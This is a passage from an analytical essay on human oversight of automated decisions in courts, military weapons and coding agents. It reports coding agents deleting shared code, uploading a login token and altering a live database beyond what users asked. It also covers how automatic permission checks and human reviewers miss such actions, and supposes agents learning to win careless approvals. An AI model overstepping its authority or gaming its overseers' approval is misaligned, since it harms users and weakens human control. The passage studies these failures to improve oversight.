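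Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror picked by lot to judge a neighbour this year knows they could be the defendant next year. A machine cannot be tried, lose its liberty or live under the precedent it sets. On this view, even if a machine's verdicts were always correct, they would lack something, because a community would no longer be judging one of its own members. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson do not claim that jurors reach better verdicts because they could be tried themselves.

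One objection is that the roles are rarely reversible. A wealthy judge is very unlikely to face eviction or apply for unemployment benefit, and an adult judge will never again be a child in custody proceedings. A defender can answer that equal standing under the law is what counts, and that a wealthy judge who steals does go on trial. That answer works better for crime than for welfare, where the officials who designed Robodebt could be fairly sure they would never receive one of its letters.

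A more damaging objection is that role reversal can count against human judges. Suppose you had to choose between a human court that convicts two innocent people in a hundred and a machine that convicts one, without knowing whether you would be the defendant, the victim or the judge. Most people would probably choose the machine. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that people may value governing themselves even when it makes decisions less accurate, as they do when they prefer elections to rule by experts. But less accurate courts would send more innocent people to prison, and the argument gives no indication of how many more would be too many.

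Even if the argument succeeds, it supports requiring much more than a final signature. Role-reversibility requires a person who really makes the decision, and most oversight policies do not ensure this. A judge who approves a machine's sentences without thinking about them could be judged in turn, but is not deciding the cases. Role-reversibility also seems to matter less for a parking fine than for a prison sentence.

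Others defend human judgment as a way to treat people as individuals. The computer scientist Reuben Binns argues that individual justice requires someone who can recognise a morally relevant difference that no rule anticipated. This is partly a claim about what machines can't do, and language models have weakened it because they can read an unusual plea and respond to its details. It is less clear that they give those details the right weight. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to American federal judges. The model's decisions followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, while sympathy influenced the judges. Whether this counts in the model's favour depends on whether one sees sympathy as a bias or as part of justice.

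### The case for machine judges

The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), argues that people have no general right to have a person make decisions about them. He suggests they should instead have a right to a well-calibrated machine. Eugene Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), proposes judging AI judges by their written opinions. If a panel of experts finds a machine's opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges, without knowing which is which, he sees no good reason to reject the machine. A court that used one could also hear cases sooner and treat similar ones alike. But language models are especially good at being persuasive, and a persuasive opinion can rest on facts that the judge got wrong.

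People may accept such courts more readily than lawyers expect. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that Americans considered proceedings fairer before a human judge than before an AI. The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing and gave reasons people could follow, and an AI that did both seemed about as fair as a human judge who did neither. The participants read about invented cases and might feel differently about their own.

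Arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it, has adopted AI faster than the courts. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. The software analyses the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews, can change and signs. Role-reversibility is a weak objection here, because two companies that choose a machine to interpret their contract are still governing themselves. Whether the human arbitrator is also a safeguard depends on how often they correct wrong drafts, which the association could measure by planting errors.

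### What accountability needs

People who demand that somebody be accountable for a decision may want an explanation, a new decision, compensation or a punishment. An official who approves individual cases can provide some of these, and the official's institution can provide others.

| What people may want | From the official who approves the case | From the institution |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Their own reasons, but often not how the software produced its score | The method, the data and the error rates, if it keeps records and must disclose them |
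| A changed decision | One case at a time, if they have the authority | Every affected case, and the software itself |
| Compensation | Rarely more than a small amount | Yes, though taxpayers provide the money when the institution is public |
| A sanction | Discipline, dismissal or prosecution | Fines, court orders or loss of powers, but not guilt or prison |

An institution can do better than the official on the first three if the law requires it to. SCHUFA, for example, could have explained its score but chose not to. The CJEU noted that when a score counts as an automated decision, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the company that produced it. A machine can also write an explanation, but that explanation may be plausible and have little to do with how the result was reached. Human officials give such explanations too, so anyone who wants to know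 whether a system discriminates will learn more from its error rates than from a machine's or an official's explanation.

A person is hardest to replace when someone must be punished. The Australian state paid for Robodebt with money from the public it had wronged. But holding a person liable does not require having a clerk approve each debt, and a clerk with seconds per case would be a poor choice for punishment. The law could instead require a named senior official to sign the decision to use the system, with the legal advice and test results attached, and make that official liable to penalties even after leaving office.

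## Weapons: human judgment over the use of force

The US military already requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before anyone may use them. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though many people believe it requires one for every attack. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that can be read as a strict requirement or a very weak one.

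### What the American directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a drone that an operator sends after one formation is semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches for any tank of that model is autonomous.

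The directive's main rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but nobody has to approve each attack. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, the US government said that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not necessarily manual control of it. On this reading, a commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks in an empty desert for an hour has exercised judgment, even if nobody sees the tanks before the drone hits them.

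That approach makes sense for some weapons, because a commander with a day to plan may judge better than an operator with five seconds. But it is a weak safety requirement, because it provides no way to show that a level of judgment was too low.

The senior review is more demanding. Three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces use it. They have to verify, for example, that the weapon will break off an attack or ask an operator for input if it cannot stay within the time and area its commander intended. Before the second approval, testers must assess the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy attempts to confuse it. This resembles the institutional oversight that Green wants for government algorithms, except that the public cannot see it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD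 stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviewers are.

Many weapons do not need the review at all. The table applies the directive's categories to some typical examples.

| Weapon | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
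| Weapon whose software proposes targets, from which an operator selects | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | Autonomous, but supervised and defensive | No |
| Drone that finds and attacks any tank of a certain model | Autonomous | Yes |
| Drone that finds and attacks people | Autonomous | Yes |
| Cyberweapon | Outside the directive | No |

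The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". No senior official then has to check whether the weapon's designers followed the rule about human judgment, though the rule still applies, as does the separate duty to carry out a legal review.

The wording changed little between 2012 and 2023. The older definition, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted it at the time, referred to intervention "by a human operator", and the newer one refers only to "an operator". A machine still cannot take the role, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The 2023 directive also dropped a requirement that sounds more important, which was that designers ensure a semi-autonomous drone would not start choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. A drone that did this would still meet the definition of an autonomous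 weapon, so it would normally need the senior review.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. Regular review makes sense for any rule that depends on what machines can currently do. But Trump also wanted to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so the yearly reviews may loosen the rule faster than the evidence justifies.

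The phrase "human judgment" appears nowhere in the memorandum. "Human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that America's competitors care little about it. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop could meet this requirement, and perhaps another program could too.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No reliable public report since then shows that the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 directive is still the latest version the public can read. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. He warned that an adversary might deliberately cause such an incident by manipulating a system the military had fielded too hastily, and that the United States could lose access to foreign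 bases as a result. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that senators have advanced their own rules. The panel's approval is not binding, but if Congress enacted such rules, the Pentagon could not rewrite them as it can rewrite a directive.

The military is preparing for autonomous warfare before the definitions are settled. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and an internal memo has since set deadlines for getting it running, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

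### The responsibility gap

Pentagon officials can leave "appropriate" undefined, but philosophers have tried to work out what purpose the person serves. One answer is that somebody must be responsible for each death. Andreas Matthias (2004) introduced the term "responsibility gap" in an article about machines that learn. People normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because the maker or user can control it, or at least predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning while in use may act in ways that neither could have foreseen, so by that standard neither deserves the blame.

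In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argues against autonomous weapons on the grounds that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. He imagines a weapon that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers can reply that they warned the military about the weapon's limits, and the commander can reply that the weapon chose the target. Blaming the machine would be pointless, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes using such a weapon is wrong.

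This is a normative claim, and a more accurate weapon would not answer it. But it applies only to a weapon so independent that nobody controls what it does, and a drone that looks for one model of tank is far less independent than that. Michael Robillard (2018) denies that there is a responsibility gap even for more advanced weapons. In his view, the machine's apparent decisions result from earlier decisions by the people who designed and programmed it. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) suggest that a high-ranking commander could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. That would give a court someone to punish, but a commander who could not predict or control the weapon would only be agreeing to serve as a moral crumple zone.

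Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) give the reply that is most useful for safety. They argue that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly, not whether somebody is to blame for each death. Engineers design bridges to withstand all but the most extreme conditions, so if a sound bridge falls in a freak storm, nobody may be at fault. A government could similarly set a strict limit on how often a weapon may kill the wrong people, and hold officials responsible for enforcing it. But the error rate is hard to measure because an enemy, unlike a storm, will study the weapon to find ways to make it fail.

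### Meaningful human control

Most governments and campaigners at the UN talks want people to keep "meaningful human control", a phrase the campaign group Article 36 made popular in 2013. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) defined it more precisely, using two conditions.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. A weapon that keeps firing at soldiers who have raised a white flag fails this condition, because surrender is a reason to stop.
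- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. An operator can press the button every time and still lack meaningful control if the weapon ignores white flags or the operator doesn't know how it selects targets.

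The definition separates tracking from tracing, which the phrase "human judgment" combines. Tracking depends mostly on capability, and engineers can test part of it by showing the weapon's software scenes of surrender and counting how often it stops. Tracing always requires a person, but that person could be a designer or a commander far from the fighting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not settle how reliably a weapon must track the right reasons, which a safety case would need to specify. The two conditions may also conflict, because software that can respond to a wide range of reasons is likely to be a large neural network, which people understand less well than a simple targeting program.

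### Twenty seconds per target

The most detailed account of human review in a recent war comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. One said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers mostly checked that the target was a man. Abraham's sources said the army knew from a check of several hundred cases that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

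If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Listening for a man's voice would reveal that a suspect's phone had passed to a woman, but not that it had passed to a brother or that the suspect had never been a militant. Reviewing fifty targets at 20 seconds each takes less than 17 minutes, which suggests that the procedure, more than a lack of time, kept the reviews so short.

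The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. The officers spoke anonymously, and no outsider has been able to check their account against the military's records. The two accounts are partly compatible. An army can require independent verification while its officers spend 20 seconds on it, just as Cigna's doctors had a duty to review claims but spent 1.2 seconds on each.

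A weapon built around such a procedure would count as semi-autonomous because an operator selects each target, so it would not need the Pentagon's senior review. *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that runs the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system itself. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also wants to update the definitions without replacing them altogether. Bringing targeting software under the review would be a clear improvement, because an operator who accepts nearly everything the software proposes adds little to a decision already made.

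### Jamming and speed

Soldiers also give up control because they can lose contact with the weapon. In Ukraine, pilots steer small attack drones by video, and jamming or a hill often cuts the signal just before the drone arrives. Many drones now carry software that flies the last stretch to the target the pilot has marked. Kateryna Bondar (2025), an analyst at CSIS, reported that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%, which would reduce the number of drones needed for each hit from about seven to one or two.

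The pilot still chooses the target, but can no longer call off the attack if a child walks into view. Jamming also gives armies a reason to let drones choose their own targets, because otherwise the mission fails if a drone loses contact before the pilot has found one. Commanders may think the software's judgment is worse than a pilot's and still prefer it to losing the drone. The human role then ends even though machines still lack C.

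Jamming does not always force this choice, because both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block, so the pilot keeps control all the way to the target. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armies have in some cases, but not yet widely, used drones that can strike targets independently.

Speed is a better and older reason for autonomy. A sailor cannot aim at several missiles that will arrive within seconds, so navies have long used guns that fire by themselves while a person watches. The Pentagon's directive exempts such weapons from senior review if they defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and target objects instead of people. The operator must be able to stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, but such attacks leave less time to notice a mistake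 than almost any other situation does.

The usual mistake is to destroy a missile that would have missed anyway, which does little harm. But crewed aircraft also count as objects. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot's crew believed the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later another Patriot unit killed a US Navy pilot. Gallego's question about friendly fire therefore applies to weapons the directive has exempted for years, as well as to whatever the revision permits.

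### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over how large the human role should be. On 9 January Hegseth ordered the department to require vendors to allow "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic refused to drop its contract's bans on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

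The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a statement on 26 February, giving a different kind of reason for each restriction. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, calling it incompatible with democratic values. On weapons, he wrote that today's AI was "simply not reliable enough" and that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. He also wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

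Anthropic's refusal to supply autonomous weapons therefore rested on their present unreliability, and it could end if they improve. Amodei argued that machines could not yet be relied on to exercise the judgment of trained soldiers, but the company was not defending a permanent human role. As is common with capability claims, he did not name an error rate or a test that would change the company's mind, so a buyer cannot plan around the refusal without knowing how reliable the weapons would have to be.

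The Pentagon objected to letting a company decide, but did not claim that Claude was ready. Its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. Officials argued that the law and the military's own policies already set the limits, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. This normative claim about who should have the final human role has some force, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But neither American law nor the directive prohibits autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" would have permitted the weapons the department said it did not want.

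OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon soon after the talks with Anthropic collapsed. The contract bars the military from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not weaken it. But the 2023 directive requires an "appropriate" level of human judgment, not human control of each attack, so the clause may prohibit very little.

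In response to Anthropic's refusal, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures and found that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. The court gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its technology during a war than to the company's financial losses. Both courts were ruling on retaliation and procurement, not on whether AI can safely select targets.

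NSPM-11 orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which the military depends. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company could not withdraw a model already in military use even if it had safety concerns. There is a good reason for the rule, since troops could die if a supplier switched off a system during a battle, but it also removes one of the few outsiders who might notice a model failing and be able to intervene.

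### Nuclear weapons

The strictest commitments to a human role concern nuclear weapons, and people usually defend them by citing what the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did on 26 September 1983. He was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported that it was a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

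Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Like Meehl's observer who knows about the broken leg, he had evidence that the machine had not used. Even in 1983, a program could have followed a rule to discount satellite warnings until radar confirmed them, so his reasoning was not beyond machines. But nobody had written that rule, and he noticed that it was needed.

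One officer's decision on one night is weak evidence of how often people would do the same. Petrov said he had not been certain, and he thought other officers on the rota, who had purely military training, might have reported an attack. He also had no authority to order a launch, and his superiors might have had doubts too.

The case for keeping a person in this role holds even if Petrov was not typical. Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false, so an officer who doubts warnings has always been right. Acting on a false alarm is also a worse mistake than dismissing a real attack, because it starts the war, whereas a country that dismisses a real attack loses the chance to fire before the missiles land but can still retaliate if it has submarines. Even a reviewer who only slows the decision down is useful, because a false alarm usually becomes clear when no missiles land. The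 main counterargument is deterrence, since an enemy might attack if it thought it could kill the people who would order a response. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders in that event, but even Perimeter kept officers on duty in a bunker.

It would be hard to show that a machine could safely replace these officers. Engineers can't test it on real nuclear attacks, and one error could kill more people than any number of correct decisions would save. The claim that machines can't do the job can therefore last much longer here than in medicine or driving, although it is just as impossible to measure how often the human officers catch errors.

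In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Their statement is narrower because it does not mention the information a leader relies on to decide. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning written by AI would control the decision in the same sense that Petrov's superiors would have if he had passed on the alarm.

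Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026). That would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but neither government put it in a written statement after the talks. The requirement is also weak, because an officer with 20 seconds per target would still count as "involved".

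### The Geneva conference

Countries are trying to write a general rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent three years on a draft. The version in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would prohibit attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons and bar states from acquiring any that they cannot use lawfully. Both provisions largely restate existing law. The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term with the one campaigners prefer. According to a United Nations transcript, the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

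The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with this work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to such negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

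Russia and the United States led the opposition. According to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR, Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, kept out observers such as the European Union, and blocked formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with some binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting that it be binding.

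Russia's stated reason was that the laws of war already cover these weapons. That reason is partly right, since attacking civilians is illegal with any weapon. But those laws were written for people who decide on attacks, and they do not specify how much of the decision a commander may leave to software.

The members reached a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The countries that wanted a treaty softened their demands in the last hours for fear of leaving with nothing. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no mandate to negotiate binding rules on "meaningful human control". Any one of the 128 members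 can still block a treaty in 2028. If they agree on one that keeps the words "context-appropriate", each government will have some freedom to decide how much human judgment its own weapons need.

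## Coding agents: people who approve each action

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, changing them and running commands on a computer. A programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the model proposes a step. Software on the programmer's computer carries out the step and returns the result. The model then proposes the next step, and this repeats until it finishes or stops to ask a question. One bad command can delete a database or publish a password, so the companies that make these agents added permission prompts. The agent pauses, shows the programmer the proposed command or change, and goes ahead only if the programmer allows it.

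The user approving each action was supposed to know what they had asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about its own coding agent, lists mistakes from an internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted parts of a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Each agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted. A user who read the approval prompt for any of these actions would probably have refused it.

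### How often users say yes

According to that post, users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97% in August. Most prompts are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove careless review. More worryingly, users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work. They can evidently disagree with the agent when they stop to read, although a plan also gives them more to disagree about.

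Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point either switched off the approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. The users themselves gave up the role of approving actions, while the agents still made mistakes that a person could have stopped.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed millions of interactions, shows that people using Claude Code turn off manual approval more often as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, they did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

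Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise no less than beginners, but differently. Beginners approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) offers some independent support. It is based on interviews with 17 developers who regularly used agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers put effort into setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent and reviewing the result. But Anthropic's explanation depends on users watching the agent while it works, and these developers rarely did.

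The interruptions are also weak evidence of safety. Users most commonly interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so part of the increase in interruptions comes from users switching to automatic approval. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks. It also describes the growth in automatic approval as a "steady accumulation of trust", but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. The usage data show that experienced users still steer their agents, but not whether they would stop a dangerous command, and a command that takes a second to run leaves no time to interrupt.

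### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic later tested this directly with 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in an artificial environment. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check run on the same commands blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

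For a safety case, it matters even more whether people catch the commands that the automatic check misses. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through. Requiring approval from both the check and a person would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain is small partly because people tended to miss the same commands as the software.

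Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the agent and benefits when the agent can work without stopping. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people probably read more carefully when their own database is at risk. People who click quickly reach fifty prompts sooner, which may explain part of the decline during a session. Even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss more than half of them.

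*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports much better results from people outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. They were stricter when the action seemed harmful. About 79% refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% stopped it from phoning the airport to confirm a flight. The prompts were few and in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal, so participants had good reason to keep reading them.

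Real approval prompts are usually harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also found that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. Designers are therefore partly to blame for the low catch rate.

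### Two hundred prompts a day

Suppose an agent shows its user 200 prompts a day, and one of them is harmful. A careful reviewer takes 8 seconds over each prompt, as Yan's participants did, and catches harmful actions about as often as they did. A habitual reviewer clicks after one second (a guess) and catches harmful actions as often as Anthropic's testers did late in a session.

| Reviewer | Time per day | Chance of stopping the harmful action |
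|---|---|---|
| Careful | 27 minutes | 60% |
| Habitual | 3 minutes | 5% |
| Automatic check | None | 89% |

The habitual reviewer seems to save 24 minutes a day, but the three minutes still spent on review achieve very little. Dividing review time by the chance of success gives about 44 minutes per harmful action stopped for the careful reviewer and about 67 for the habitual one. With one harmful action a day, the careful reviewer has only an 8% chance of stopping all five in a working week. The automatic check has a 56% chance, which is still poor if any one of the five could destroy a company's data.

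Yan's participants also refused about 6% of the actions the task needed. At that rate, the careful reviewer refuses 12 harmless actions a day. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the review is worth having only if a harmful action does at least 20 times as much damage as a needless refusal. That condition is easy to meet, because the agent can usually try another way after a refusal, while a deleted database may be gone for good. Careful review is therefore a real safeguard, but it requires somebody to stay careful through 199 harmless prompts every day.

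### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say people need to supervise agents as they work, because some mistakes are irreversible and nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance. The supervisor has to stay alert, follow what the agent is doing, and know the work well enough to judge it. But current agents leave one person both getting a task done and checking how the agent does it, and they produce text faster than anyone can read. The supervisor starts approving actions without much thought, loses track of the work, and eventually loses the skill to assess it. Developers may then treat these careless approvals as a sign of success and train the next agent to get more of them.

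This extends Bainbridge's irony of automation to a new machine, and much of the evidence comes from older ones.

| Step in the argument | Evidence from coding agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People approve without paying attention | Users' own accounts; Anthropic's planted commands | Research on automation bias and on bored operators of unmanned vehicles |
| They lose track of the agent's work | Interviews with 17 developers; observation of four | A 1995 study of operators who had to take over from automation |
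| They lose the skill to judge it | Almost none | The Polish colonoscopy study; brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot |
| Careless approvals make later agents harder to oversee | None | Studies of chatbots that flatter their users |

The first step now has good direct evidence, and the second has a little. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four engineers use an agent to write a short script. All four were attentive at first but became less so as the agent produced more text, and afterwards none could say how many functions the script contained. Four people are far too few to show how common this is.

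The later steps are much less certain. The colonoscopy result may be an accident of timing, and lower brain activity during a task isn't the same as a lasting loss of skill. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers happened within a single session, so it is a sign of fatigue or habit, which a break might cure. Lost skill would be worse, because a company could not fix it with shorter shifts. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop through training as potential.

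They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to assess, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as it goes, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree these would help, but point out that a tired person won't read them and that explanations can also make people trust a wrong answer. The third is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody will need to watch them. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that the law requires oversight now, and that agents trained on the approval of inattentive people may learn to be persuasive instead of correct.

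These replies are mostly convincing, but they leave out that a second machine could do the checking. Mitchell and colleagues want automated checks to supplement human review. They also propose supports such as breaks, rotations and grouping related actions into one decision. Their most useful proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's work and send reviewers who miss them for rest or retraining. Their evidence that people are bad at approving actions can equally support asking for their approval less often, which is what the companies have done.

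### What replaced the prompt

Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code in August 2026, and every plan has started in that mode since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The agent can read files and edit those in its own project without asking, because the user can undo the edits. A separate model checks riskier actions, such as most shell commands, first with a quick filter and then by reasoning about whatever the filter flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

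Anthropic published error rates for an early version of the check. It blocked 0.4% of a sample of 10,000 harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had taken actions the user had not authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the check had classed the action as dangerous but wrongly counted it as approved by the user. Anthropic advised against using the check in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems. The safety firm Apollo Research later helped strengthen the check, whose miss rate on deliberately difficult artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

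*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from an outside test of three products on routine maintenance tasks. The researchers recorded every action that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say to keep colleagues' files.

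| Product | Out-of-scope actions the check approved | Same actions judged again after the user's limits were written down |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 8% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 93% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 80% | 20% |

Anthropic's testers and its automatic check had faced obviously dangerous commands. Most of the actions in this test looked ordinary, and 132 of the 143 broke a rule that was not in the request or anything the agent had read. Using a stronger model for the check did not reliably help, but writing the rule down helped a great deal. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules included, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

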